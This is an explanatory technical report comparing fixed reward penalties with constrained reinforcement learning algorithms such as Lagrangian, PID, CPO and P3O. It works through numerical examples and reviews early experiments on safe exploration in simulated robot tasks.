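# Fixed reward penalties compared with constrained reinforcement learning algorithms: what the experiments show

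## What is being compared?

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. Some trials can do damage, such as when a robot hits a person or a car hits another car in pursuit of a higher reward. One remedy is to subtract a fixed amount from the reward each time the agent does something unsafe. Another is to specify how much unsafe behaviour is acceptable and have the training algorithm set the size of the penalty.

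OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced a set of simulated test environments, illustrates the difference with a self-driving car that earns money for every trip and pays a fine for every collision. In ordinary RL, the designer chooses a fixed fine before training. If trips pay well enough, the car can still earn the most by driving recklessly. In constrained RL, the designer chooses an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm adjusts the fine until the car meets that rate.

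### A robot, a goal and some hazards

The research paper behind that announcement, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019), includes a navigation task that is simple enough to use for defining terms. A simulated robot drives across a flat plane towards a goal. Each time it arrives, the goal moves to a new place. Circles on the ground mark hazards, which the robot should avoid but can drive through. Each attempt, called an episode, lasts 1,000 time steps.

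At every step the environment produces two numbers, a reward and a cost. The reward is higher when the robot moves towards the goal or reaches it. The cost is 1 if the robot is in a hazard and 0 otherwise. An episode's return is the sum of its rewards, and its total cost is the sum of its costs. The policy is the rule that turns what the robot senses into an action, or into probabilities over actions, and training adjusts this rule. Because the layout of the hazards changes at random between episodes, a policy is judged by its average, or expected, return and total cost.

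The cost budget, written d, is the highest expected cost per episode that the designer allows. Ray and colleagues set d = 25, so a policy within the budget spends on average no more than 25 of its 1,000 steps in a hazard. A policy is feasible if its measured cost is within the budget.

### Two optimisation problems

The standard mathematical model of RL is the Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a reward. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds one or more costs, each with a limit. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, credit the framework to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. With a single cost, the problem is to find the policy π that solves:

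maximise Return(π) subject to Cost(π) ≤ d

where both quantities are expected values per episode. Cost below the budget earns no extra credit, so a policy with a cost of 3 has no advantage over one with a cost of 24. Ray and colleagues regard this as the natural shape of a safety requirement, because there is usually a point beyond which further reductions no longer make a system meaningfully safer.

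The fixed-penalty problem has no budget in it:

maximise Return(π) − w × Cost(π)

The designer chooses the penalty weight w before training and keeps it constant. Because returns and costs are both sums over time steps, this problem can be solved by running an ordinary RL algorithm on a modified reward, which is the reward minus w times the cost at each step. The algorithm itself does not have to change, which is much of the appeal. An agent trained this way is the fixed-penalty baseline in the experiments that follow. In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue for constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning. They object that the level of cost a fixed-penalty model reaches is a by-product of the weight, with no stated level to check it against.

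A constrained algorithm takes d as an input. Many such algorithms also subtract cost times a multiplier λ from reward, but they adjust λ during training. The two approaches therefore differ mainly in what the designer has to specify and in whether the weight on cost can change.

### An example with three policies

Suppose the robot can learn only three policies. The fast policy drives straight through hazards, the careful policy steers around most of them, and the idle policy barely moves. The last three columns give each policy's score, which is its return minus w times its cost, for three values of the weight w.

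| Policy | Return | Cost | Score at w = 0.2 | Score at w = 1 | Score at w = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 100 | 60 | 88 | 40 | −200 |
| Careful | 80 | 20 | 76 | 60 | −20 |
| Idle | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

With a budget of 25, the fast policy is infeasible. The careful and idle policies are both feasible, and the careful one has the higher return, so it solves the constrained problem. A penalty with weight w also selects the careful policy if it scores higher than the other two. It beats fast when 80 − 20w > 100 − 60w, which means w > 0.5, and it beats idle when 80 − 20w > 10, which means w < 3.5. Any weight between 0.5 and 3.5 therefore gives the same answer as the constraint, and a designer who happened to pick 1, 2 or 3 would lose nothing by using a penalty.

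If the careful policy instead returns only 30, it is still the best of the three within the budget. But it now beats fast only when w is above 1.75 and beats idle only when w is below 1, so no weight makes it the preferred policy. As w rises, the preferred policy switches directly from fast to idle at w = 1.5.

A graph of return against cost shows why. A straight line from idle to fast passes through a return of 40 at a cost of 20. A weight can select the careful policy only if its return lies above that line, and 30 lies below it. Ramirez and colleagues explain that, in general, a fixed weighted sum reaches only the points of the trade-off curve that lie on its convex envelope, roughly the outline of a string stretched over the curve. They prove that fixed weights fail on a one-variable problem, which is to minimise cos x while keeping sin x below a limit between 0 and 1, for x between 0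 and π/2. Every coefficient below 1 leads to x = π/2, which violates the limit. Every coefficient above 1 leads to x = 0, which keeps sin x further below the limit than necessary and gives the worst possible value of the objective.

A CMDP also allows random mixtures of policies, for instance by drawing one at the start of each episode, and this changes the best solution in the altered example. Drawing fast with probability 5/12 and idle with probability 7/12 gives an average cost of exactly 25 and an average return of 47.5, compared with 30 for careful. No penalty weight singles out this mixture, because it is optimal only at w = 1.5, where fast, idle and every mixture of the two score 10.

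### Three questions that studies often run together

Saying that a penalty "works" can mean that some weight leads to the desired behaviour, that a designer can find such a weight with reasonable effort, or that an agent trained with it actually behaves that way. Published comparisons often test one of these claims and draw conclusions about another.

**Can some weight reach the desired behaviour?** The answer depends on the problem itself, not on any training run. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that weights and budgets trace out the same Pareto front if policies can randomise and at least one policy meets the limits with room to spare. The Pareto front is the set of trade-offs at which return cannot rise without some other objective getting worse. Random mixing fills in the dent in the curve that caused the problem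 described above.

However, a weighted reward can match the trade-offs without recovering the policy. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an agent that moves between a base and two sites. It must spend at least a third of its time at each site and as much of the rest as possible at the base. Choosing at random between the two available moves achieves this exactly. If the weights on both sites are below 1, the best policy under the weighted reward spends half its time at the base, which leaves too little for the sites. If either weight is above 1, the best policy stays permanently at the site with the larger weight. If both weights equal 1, every policy gets the same score, so the right policy is optimal but the reward doesn't distinguish it from the others.

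*ReLOAD* (2023) uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the mistaken belief that one can find the ideal multipliers, freeze them and solve an ordinary RL problem. The belief is mistaken because, as the blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) explains, an ordinary Markov decision process always has an optimal policy that involves no randomness, while a CMDP may not. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) gives a small example in which the best constrained policy takes one of two actions with probability 2/3, while a solver with a fixed weight will often return a policy that always takes the same action.

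How much this matters in practice is less clear. In the original version of the three-policy example, the best mixture uses the careful policy in seven episodes out of eight and the fast policy in the other, for a return of 82.5. A penalty that selects the careful policy every time gives a return of 80. The loss can be far larger in other problems, but randomised policies raise questions of accountability and explainability in applications such as autonomous driving, as the same blog post points out. Constrained algorithms may not escape the difficulty either. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues show that in the monitoring problem a learned multiplier keeps oscillating, and the policy oscillates with it. The behaviour averaged over time meets the requirement, but the policy in force when training stops may not.

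**How hard is it to find a suitable weight?** The interval from 0.5 to 3.5 took two lines of algebra because the table was given. A designer would first have to train the policy in each row. The interval also depends on the units of the reward. If every reward doubles, the suitable weights run from 1 to 7, while the budget remains 25 unsafe steps. Paternain and colleagues write that tuning the weights can be as hard as solving the RL problem itself. They argue this but do not measure it, and constrained algorithms also have settings that need tuning.

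**Does the trained agent reach the best policy in practice?** Both optimisation problems describe the best possible policy, which learning algorithms only approximate. In the example, weights of 0.6 and 3 are equally good in theory but may not be in training. A robot that blunders into hazards in its first episodes is penalised five times as heavily at the higher weight, and it may learn to sit still before it learns that goals are worth reaching. Constrained algorithms can also miss their target. Ramirez and colleagues, who favour these algorithms, acknowledge that the algorithms' updates may oscillate or even diverge.

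When a study trains an agent at only one penalty weight and the agent turns out unsafe or useless, the result could mean that no weight would have worked, that the researchers picked a poor one, or that the weight was good but the training went badly. Telling these explanations apart requires at least a penalty sweep, in which researchers train a separate agent at each of several weights.

### The objections of Ray, Achiam and Amodei

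Ray and colleagues proposed constrained RL as the standard formalism for safe exploration and gave two reasons for rejecting fixed penalties. First, designers have no invertible map from a desired safety specification to the correct penalty weight that they could check before running the algorithm. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may fail to learn anything. Second, a fixed trade-off does not address a requirement to stay safe throughout training, even if its optimal policy avoids hazards.

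They add that earlier researchers had observed both problems in practice, citing three works. In one of these, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), *Constrained Policy Optimization*, a weight of 1 led to massive costs on one task, and a weight of 5 led to agents that never learned to earn reward. The citing paper's own experiments covered agents that ignored cost and agents trained with constrained algorithms, but no fixed-penalty baseline, so its two objections are best read as hypotheses.

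The three-policy example supports the objection about the missing map. The careful policy is optimal for every budget from 20 up to just under 60 and for every weight between 0.5 and 3.5, so neither number can be worked out from the other. But theory does provide something close to a map when the agent must never fail. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves that in systems without randomness, there is always a finite penalty on failure at or above which the optimal controller is both safe and optimal for the constrained task. Likewise, in the example, only the idle policy meets a budget of zero, and it is optimal for every weight above 3.5.

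Two other papers work out how large the penalty has to be. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) treats unsafe states as traps in which the agent pays a penalty p at every step for ever. Suppose that an unsafe action leads into a trap within H steps, that rewards lie between r_min and r_max, and that each step into the future counts for a factor γ less than the one before. The most an unsafe action can earn is r_max for H steps, followed by the endless penalty. The least a safe action can earn is r_min for ever. The safe action is always better if:

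p > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H − r_max

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the threshold is about 0.11 when H is 10 and about 1.73 when H is 100. The penalty must be larger when a mistake takes longer to turn into a failure.

In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) allow for chance and look for the smallest penalty at which optimal policies minimise the probability of ending in an unsafe state. Their bound is the gap between the highest and lowest reward, multiplied by the longest expected time to the end of an episode and divided by a measure of how much the agent's choices affect whether it ends up safe. These quantities are hard to know in advance, so their algorithm estimates the penalty from the agent's predictions of future reward and updates it during training. The penalty is then no longer fixed, but the designer still does not have to set a budget.

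A designer cannot use any of these results to work out which weight corresponds to a budget of 25. Massiani and colleagues also note that computing the smallest sufficient penalty is often impossible, and that an arbitrarily large one, though harmless in theory, may lead to poor exploration. The part of the objection that remains is a testable prediction that, where some unsafe behaviour is tolerable, a weight chosen without trial runs will usually miss the budget or sacrifice a good deal of return. Evidence against this prediction would be experiments in which a wide range of weights performs well, or in which a weight tuned on one task also works on others.

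The objection about safety during training requires a different measurement, because evaluating the final policy reveals little about how safe training was. Ray and colleagues recommend the cost rate, which is the total cost over all of training divided by the number of steps. With a budget of 25 and episodes of 1,000 steps, training that stays within the budget on average has a cost rate of at most 0.025. If the objection is right, a constrained algorithm should have a lower cost rate than a fixed-penalty baseline whose final policy has a similar return and cost.

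There are reasons to doubt that it will. According to Ramirez and colleagues, multipliers typically start at zero, so the agent ignores cost at first, while a fixed penalty applies from the first step. Ray and colleagues concede that standard agents that learn without a model of their environment or a store of past experience must keep running into unsafe events to learn about them. This limitation applies equally to agents with a learned multiplier and agents with a fixed weight.

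## How do constrained algorithms set the weight on safety?

Most of the constrained algorithms in the published comparisons weigh cost against reward at every update. Lagrangian methods adjust the weight in response to the cost of recent episodes, while projection-based methods calculate a new one each time from a prediction of what the next update will do. Nearly all of these algorithms build on TRPO or PPO, two ordinary RL algorithms.

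### How TRPO and PPO limit each update

Both algorithms train a policy in rounds. In each round, the agent runs a batch of episodes with its current policy, and the algorithm estimates each action's advantage, meaning how much more reward it leads to than the policy's average behaviour in the same state. Training then makes actions with positive advantages more likely. But the estimates are for the old policy and become less reliable as the new policy moves away from it, so one oversized update can make a working policy perform much worse.

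Trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which John Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2015, puts an explicit limit on the change:

maximise the expected advantage of the new policy, subject to KL(new policy, old policy) ≤ δ

KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. TRPO uses it to compare the probabilities that the old and new policies give to each action, averaged over the states the agent visited. The trust region is the set of policies whose divergence from the old policy is within the limit. To solve its optimization problem, TRPO needs the Fisher information matrix, which describes how fast the divergence grows as the network's parameters move in each direction. This matrix is very large for a neural network.

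Proximal policy optimization (PPO), from 2017, gets a similar effect using gradients alone. Let r be the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and let A be its advantage. PPO maximises the average of:

min( r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

The clip function holds r between its two limits. If the old policy chose a good action 10% of the time and ε is 0.2, raising the probability to 12% improves the objective, but raising it further does not. For a bad action, the objective stops improving once the probability falls to 8%. The policy can still change by more than this, so some implementations also end the round early when the KL divergence grows too large.

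The constrained versions estimate a second set of advantages from the cost signal. *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2022) uses the same formula for cost as for reward, but with max in place of min. For both reward and cost, the algorithm therefore uses the more pessimistic of two estimates.

### Lagrangian methods

Ray and colleagues describe PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian as ordinary PPO and TRPO with adaptive penalties. After each batch of episodes, the algorithm compares the measured cost with the budget and changes the multiplier:

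λ ← max(0, λ + step size × (measured cost − d))

The algorithm then updates the policy to increase return minus the multiplier λ times cost. The max keeps λ from going negative, because a negative λ would reward unsafe behaviour.

A simplified example shows how this can go wrong. The budget is 25, the robot's cost starts at 45, the multiplier λ starts at 0 and the step size is 0.05. Assume that each policy update changes the cost by 20 × (1 − λ), so that a multiplier of 1 exactly offsets the reward gained by cutting through hazards. The cost then rises by 20 when λ is 0, stays the same when λ is 1 and falls by 20 when λ is 2.

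| Update | Measured cost | Cost minus budget | New λ | Cost after the policy update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | +20 | 1 | 45 |
| 2 | 45 | +20 | 2 | 25 |
| 3 | 25 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | −20 | 1 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | −20 | 0 | 25 |

At the third update the cost is on budget, but the multiplier is twice as large as it should be. The multiplier is a running total of past violations, so it falls only after the cost drops below the budget. The cost therefore overshoots to 5, and the robot gives up return that the budget would have allowed. By the fifth update the multiplier has fallen to 0, which is too low, and the sixth update brings the cost back to 45, restarting the cycle. The cost averages 25 over the cycle, but a researcher who stopped training at an arbitrary point could report 5, 25 or 45.

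Real training is noisier than this, and the cycles may die out. But Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, saw oscillation or slow-settling overshoot in a majority of the Safety Gym environments when they used the ordinary Lagrangian method. On a task where a four-legged robot presses buttons, the cost and multiplier curves were a quarter of a cycle out of step. On another task, larger step sizes made the swings shorter and smaller but eventually reduced return. Theory favors smaller steps, however. Stooke and colleagues point out that convergence proofs have relied on the multiplier changing more slowly than the policy, which implies that many policies may violate the budget before the penalty takes full effect.

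If the multiplier's step size is zero, the multiplier keeps its initial value throughout training. The budget then has no influence on the policy, and the method is a fixed penalty whose weight w equals the initial λ. Researchers can therefore test the value of adaptation fairly cleanly by running the same code with zero and nonzero step sizes for the multiplier.

The multiplier's effect is harder to isolate when comparing separate programs. A fixed-penalty baseline can combine cost with reward and learn a single estimate of future value. Stooke and colleagues estimate future reward and future cost separately because the multiplier may change quickly. A difference in results could therefore come from the separate estimates as well as from the multiplier.

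### Faster reactions with PID control

Engineers have long had to deal with controllers that overshoot. Stooke and colleagues observe that the ordinary multiplier update is what control theory calls integral control, since it adds up past errors. They replace it with a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) rule, a standard design in industrial control:

λ = max(0, K_P × E + K_I × I + K_D × D)

E is the current cost minus the budget. I is the running sum of E, which the algorithm keeps at or above zero. D is the increase in cost since the previous update, or zero if the cost fell. The designer chooses the three gains, K_P, K_I and K_D. If K_P and K_D are zero, the rule is the ordinary Lagrangian method with step size K_I.

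The proportional term responds to the current size of the violation. In the example above, let K_P and K_I both be 0.05. At the first update each term contributes 1, so λ is 2 and the cost drops from 45 to 25. At the second update E is zero, so the proportional term is also zero. The integral term leaves λ at 1, which is just enough to hold the cost at 25. The cost reaches exactly 25 only because the numbers are convenient, but in general the proportional term raises λ as soon as a violation appears and stops contributing when the violation ends.

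The integral term is still necessary because the proportional term is zero when the cost is at its limit. Without the weight that the integral term maintains, training to maximize reward would raise the cost again.

The derivative term can raise the multiplier before the agent violates the constraint. If the cost climbs from 5 to 15 under a budget of 25, D is 10 and the term adds 10 × K_D to the multiplier. Because the rule ignores decreases in cost, it does not slow the agent's return to safety.

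Stooke and colleagues also divide the whole objective by 1 + λ, because a large multiplier inflates the policy update and can destabilise learning. When λ is 1, reward and cost each get half the total weight, and when λ is 9, reward gets 10% and cost gets 90%. They apply the same scaling to their ordinary Lagrangian baselines, so it does not explain the difference they report between those baselines and their own method.

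Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) treat the same delay differently in *CSPO*. Their algorithm keeps the ordinary multiplier but adds a temporary extra weight while the predicted cost is over budget. The extra weight is larger where the cost responds weakly to changes in the policy's parameters and smaller where it responds strongly, because a big correction there would overshoot.

### Projection-based methods

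A Lagrangian method reacts to costs that the agent has already incurred. Constrained policy optimization (CPO), the algorithm in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, instead predicts the cost of the next policy and looks for an update that stays within the budget. It adds a cost limit to TRPO's problem and simplifies the result by treating return and cost as straight-line functions of the parameters:

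maximise g · x subject to C + a · x ≤ d and ½ x · Hx ≤ δ

Here x is the change in the parameters, g and a are the gradients of return and cost, C is the current cost, and H is the Fisher matrix. The first condition keeps the predicted cost within the budget. The second keeps the new policy inside the trust region.

In a simple example, a policy has only two parameters and the trust region is a circle of radius 1. The return gradient is (4, 3) and the cost gradient is (5, 0), so only the first parameter affects cost. The current cost is 24 and the budget is 25.

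| Method | Change in parameters | Predicted change in return | Predicted cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | (0.8, 0.6) | +5.0 | 28 |
| CPO | (0.2, 0.98) | +3.7 | 25 |
| PCPO | (0.2, 0.6) | +2.6 | 25 |

TRPO changes the parameters in the direction that increases return fastest, regardless of cost. CPO changes the first parameter only as far as the cost limit allows and uses the rest of its permitted step to change the second.

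CPO also puts a weight on cost, although the designer never sees it. Its update follows the direction H⁻¹(g − νa), where ν is the weight that brings the predicted cost to the limit. In this example ν is about 0.68. If the current cost were 15, TRPO's step would give a predicted cost of 19, which is within the limit, so ν would be 0. Ray and colleagues describe CPO as a form of TRPO that calculates a penalty coefficient from scratch at each update. Because CPO keeps no running total of past violations, it avoids the cause of the oscillation in the Lagrangian example.

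Sometimes no permitted update meets the budget. If the current cost is 40, the lowest predicted cost that any step inside the circle can reach is 35. CPO then takes a recovery step, which ignores reward and moves as far as the trust region allows in the direction that lowers cost fastest. Here that direction is (−1, 0), and the step reduces the predicted return by 4.

Projection-based constrained policy optimization (PCPO) first takes TRPO's reward step. If the result breaks the cost limit, PCPO then moves to the nearest policy predicted to satisfy it. In the table, this projection moves the first parameter back from 0.8 to 0.2 and leaves the second unchanged. PCPO therefore ends with a smaller gain in return than CPO, which solves for reward and cost together. The update rule that Belouadah and colleagues give for PCPO puts no limit on the length of the projection. With a current cost of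 40, it would move the first parameter to −3, three times the radius of the trust region. The predicted cost would reach 25 in a single update, but the prediction is less reliable at that distance.

Two later methods avoid the Fisher matrix and need only gradients. First-order constrained optimization in policy space (FOCOPS) begins by working out the ideal new probability of each action, regardless of whether the network can produce it:

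new probability ∝ old probability × exp( (A_r − ν × A_c) / temperature )

A_r and A_c are the reward and cost advantages. Suppose the old policy is equally likely to choose a bold or a cautious action. Both advantages are 0.5 for the bold action and −0.5 for the cautious one. With a temperature of 1, the ideal probability of the bold action is 73% when ν is 0, 50% when ν is 1 and 27% when ν is 2. FOCOPS then trains the network to match these probabilities as closely as it can.

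Constrained update projection (CUP), like PCPO, takes a reward step and then a projection step. In the reward step, it replaces TRPO's hard limit on KL divergence with a penalty. In the projection step, it adds a similar penalty to the predicted cost, so the more the new policy differs from the old one, the further below the budget its predicted cost must be.

These methods partly overlap with the Lagrangian family. Zhang and colleagues list an initial value and a learning rate for ν in FOCOPS, and the multiplier in PPO-Lagrangian has both too. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2024) note in *Exterior Penalty Policy Optimization with Penalty Metric Network under Constraints* that CPO, PCPO, FOCOPS and CUP all introduce multipliers when solving their subproblems.

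### Where the predictions go wrong

The safety of a projection-based method is limited by the accuracy of its cost predictions, which can differ from the agent's actual cost because they rely on several approximations.

One concerns where the agent goes. CPO estimates the new policy's cost from the states that the old policy visited. A robot that learns a new route will meet hazards that its earlier episodes barely touched. *Constrained Policy Optimization* bounds the resulting error in terms of cost discounted by a factor γ per step:

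Cost(new policy) ≤ d + √(2δ) × γ × m / (1 − γ)²

Here m is the largest average cost advantage, positive or negative, of the new policy's actions in any state. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, both common choices, the permitted excess is about 1,400 × m. If m is 0.1, the bound allows an excess of 140, but an agent that incurs a cost of 1 at every step forever has a discounted cost of only 100. The guarantee therefore rules out nothing at these settings unless m is much smaller. The same paper derives a stricter update that keeps every policy within the budget if the first one is, but does not use it in practice because its steps would be too small.

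The straight-line approximation is another source of error. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) warn in *Safety-Gymnasium* that CPO's simplified functions and its use of the inverse Fisher matrix occasionally produce inappropriate updates. FOCOPS and CUP avoid these two approximations but still estimate cost from the old policy's data. FOCOPS also depends on how closely the network can reproduce its ideal probabilities. Every method here works from a limited batch of episodes, so the measured cost is also noisy.

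CPO does not correct for cost predictions that are consistently too low. If the limit is 25 and each prediction is 3 units too low, a step meant to keep the cost at 25 raises it to 28. The next step is meant to bring the cost back down to 25, but it stays at 28. A Lagrangian multiplier would keep rising for as long as the cost exceeded the limit, but CPO calculates each step afresh and does not accumulate past excesses. Zhang and colleagues suggest that approximation error may be why CPO ended training over the limit in their experiments.

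### Switching between reward and cost

CRPO, a 2021 algorithm, does not use a multiplier. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) describes it as taking a step to improve reward when the estimated cost is within the budget and a step to reduce cost when it is not. Each update therefore gives all the weight to one of the two signals. If the budget is 25, for example, a rise in a robot's estimated cost from 24 to 26 switches its training from reaching goals to avoiding hazards. The designer can add a tolerance so that small violations do not trigger the switch.

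### Penalties on the reward and penalties on the loss

Several constrained algorithms go by the name of "penalty methods", which invites confusion with the fixed-penalty baseline. Penalized proximal policy optimization (P3O), the algorithm of Zhang and colleagues, is the one that appears most often in the comparisons. It minimises PPO's usual loss plus a term of the form:

κ × max(0, predicted cost − d)

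The loss is the quantity that training reduces, and κ is a constant or slowly changing coefficient. P3O's loss penalty is zero as long as the policy's predicted cost is within the budget. With a budget of 25, a policy with a cost of 20 is penalized by 20 × w under a fixed reward penalty but not penalized under P3O. Changing the reward at individual time steps could not reproduce P3O's penalty, because it depends on the policy's average cost over whole episodes.

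Of the three policies from the previous section, the careful one has a return of 80 and the idle one 10. Both are within the budget, so a loss penalty doesn't change their scores. The fast policy exceeds the budget by 35 and scores 100 − 35κ. The careful policy therefore scores highest for any κ above about 0.57, with no upper limit, whereas a fixed weight above 3.5 made the idle policy score highest. When the careful policy returned only 30, no fixed weight could select it, but a loss penalty selects it for any κ above 2. If the robot can also mix policies at random, a κ above 1.5 leads to the best feasible mixture.

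This fits Zhang and colleagues' theorem that the penalised and constrained problems have the same solutions if the penalty weight κ is at least as large as the multiplier that solves the constrained problem for a given update. In practice κ cannot be arbitrarily large, because the worst-case error from using the old policy's data grows in proportion to κ. Zhang and colleagues also share Ray and colleagues' objection that nothing connects the size of a reward penalty to the safety that results.

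Interior-point policy optimization (IPO) uses a logarithmic penalty. It adds (1/t) × log(d − cost) to the objective, where d is the cost budget and t controls the strength of the penalty. With t = 1 and a budget of 25, the effective weight on cost rises from 0.1 at a cost of 15 to 1 at 24 and 10 at 24.9. The logarithm is undefined once the cost reaches the budget, so IPO must start from a policy that is within budget. Gao and colleagues criticise this requirement, and they argue that P3O's linear penalty is too weak to correct severe violations quickly.

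Exterior penalty policy optimization (EPO) uses a linear penalty for small violations, a quadratic one for large violations and a blend of the two in between. In the theoretical version, the penalty is zero for policies within the budget. The implemented version smooths the corner at the boundary, so it still slightly penalizes policies that are already within the budget.

P3O, IPO and EPO take the cost limit d as an input and treat feasible and infeasible policies differently. They are therefore constrained algorithms, and their results are not evidence about fixed reward penalties. The fixed-penalty baseline in *CRAX* is PPOCost, which treats cost as negative reward.

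P3O also has more than one version. Zhang and colleagues' pseudocode multiplies κ by a factor above 1 at every step until it reaches a cap, and never lowers it, but their list of settings gives a fixed κ of 20. They explain that rescaling the advantages to a standard range lets one value work across tasks, and report that both versions perform well.

Tomilin and colleagues use a third rule. They start κ at 0.01, multiply it by 1.1 to raise it or 0.9 to lower it, and cap it at 50. Going from 0.01 to 20 would take 80 consecutive increases, so their agent begins training with almost no penalty. This may be one reason why, on most tasks, P3O broke the budget more during training than the three other methods they compared. The "P3O" results in the two papers therefore come from algorithms that behave quite differently early in training.

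### What the designer has to set

Constrained algorithms replace the penalty weight with a budget, but they usually need other settings too. In *CRAX*, PPOCost has one cost setting, a weight of 1.0. The PID method needs three gains (Tomilin and colleagues use 10, 0.01 and 0.01), caps on the integral term and the multiplier, and a smoothing constant for the derivative. CRPO needs only a tolerance, which they set to zero.

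Published step sizes do not always carry over from one program to another. Tomilin and colleagues use a multiplier step size of 3, compared with 0.05 in the example above, but they apply it to cost per time step. In an episode of 1,000 steps, an excess cost of 20 is 0.02 per step and raises the multiplier by 0.06. The same excess raised it by 1 in the example.

The table leaves out settings that a method shares with ordinary PPO or TRPO, such as the policy learning rate and trust region size.

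| Method | Where the weight on cost comes from | What the designer sets |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-penalty baseline | Constant throughout training | Penalty weight w |
| PPO-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian | Running total of past violations | Budget d, initial λ, multiplier step size |
| PID-Lagrangian | Current violation, past violations and recent increase in cost | Budget d, three gains, any caps and smoothing |
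| CPO | Solved afresh at each update | Budget d, numerical settings for the Fisher matrix and for shortening steps that fail a check |
| PCPO | Implied by the projection after each reward step | Budget d, distance measure for the projection |
| FOCOPS | Multiplier ν inside a formula for ideal action probabilities | Budget d, initial ν and its step size, temperature |
| CUP | Implied by the projection after each reward step | Budget d, strength of the KL charge in each of the two steps |
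| CRPO | All or nothing, depending on whether cost is over budget | Budget d, tolerance |
| P3O, original | Zero within the budget, κ above it | Budget d, and either a fixed κ or its initial value, growth factor and cap |
| P3O, *CRAX* version | Zero within the budget, an adaptive κ above it | Budget d, initial κ, factors for raising and lowering it, cap |
| IPO | Grows without limit as cost approaches the budget | Budget d, barrier setting t, a feasible starting policy |
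| EPO | Grows with the size of the violation | Budget d, schedule for the penalty factor, rule for blending linear and quadratic penalties |

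## What did the first constrained RL papers find when they tested fixed penalties?

Between 2017 and 2020, the inventors of several constrained algorithms compared them with fixed penalties whose weights they chose themselves. *Constrained Policy Optimization* includes a short test of CPO against three penalty weights. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) compares RCPO, a Lagrangian method, with four weights. *Value constrained model-free continuous control* (Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues, 2019) compares its method with fixed penalties on a simulated four-legged robot that had to walk at a set speed using as little power as possible. *Balancing Constraints and Rewards with Meta-Gradient D4PG* (Calian, Mankowitz and colleagues, 2020) compares four weights with two Lagrangian methods on four control tasks.

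| Source | Task | Penalty weights | Gap between neighbouring weights | Seeds | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Constrained Policy Optimization* | Running in a circle | 1, 5, 50 | 5 and 10 times | Not stated for this test | Cost of at most 10 |
| Tessler and colleagues | Six simulated robots | 0, 0.00001, 0.1, 100 | 10,000 and 1,000 times above zero | Not stated | Average torque of at most 25% |
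| Bohez and colleagues | Walking at five target speeds | 0.0001, 0.0003, 0.001, 0.003 | About 3 times | 4 | Speed of at least 0.1 to 0.5 m/s |
| Calian and colleagues | Four control tasks | 0.1, 1, 10, 100 | 10 times | 8 | Three cost budgets per task |

### Untested weights

In the CPO test, a four-legged "ant" earns reward by running around a circle with a radius of 10. The safe area is a strip extending only 3 units either side of the centre, and each step outside it incurs a cost of 1. The budget is 10 per 500-step episode. The ants were unsafe at a penalty weight of 1 and earned no reward at 5. The researchers concluded that fixed penalties can be highly sensitive to the choice of weight.

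However, they tried no weights between 1 and 5. In the earlier three-policy example, the careful policy wins at any weight between 0.5 and 3.5, but a designer who tried only 0.4 and 4 would get the fast policy and then the idle one. The designer would get the same two results in the altered version, where no weight selects the careful policy. Runs at 2, 3 and 4 would have helped show which of these situations applied to the ant.

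The weights 1 and 5 are also hard to apply elsewhere because the researchers added a second term to the cost, the predicted probability that the ant would leave the strip within the next 20 steps. A weight of 5 on this sum is harsher than a weight of 5 on the cost alone. CPO constrained the same sum, so the comparison was even.

In the same paper, the researchers also tested a Lagrangian baseline, which learns its multiplier. Its constraint value on the ant task spiked after the ant learned to run. They tried two step sizes for the multiplier and reported results for the better one. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 instead of 0 kept a simpler robot within its constraint limit but could reduce its return substantially. The results therefore favour CPO over both fixed penalties and the Lagrangian baseline, but provide little evidence on whether Lagrangian methods beat fixed penalties.

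Tessler and colleagues left much wider gaps between the fixed penalties they tested. They trained six standard simulated robots with PPO for a million time steps each and limited average motor torque to 25% to prolong the motors' life. Each cell below gives the return, then the torque.

| Robot | No penalty | w = 0.00001 | w = 0.1 | w = 100 | RCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 94.4 (30.4%) | 65.1 (37.4%) | 16.5 (32.8%) | 11.7 (2.4%) | 72.7 (24.0%) |
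| Walker2d | 3,364.1 (24.6%) | 3,198.9 (28.4%) | 823.5 (13.6%) | 266.1 (17.8%) | 591.6 (25.2%) |
| Hopper | 2,610.7 (31.5%) | 1,768.2 (31.4%) | 865.9 (15.7%) | 329.4 (14.3%) | 1,138.5 (26.0%) |
| Humanoid | 617.1 (28.6%) | 617.1 (28.1%) | 1,151.8 (28.5%) | 119.4 (30.5%) | 606.1 (24.3%) |
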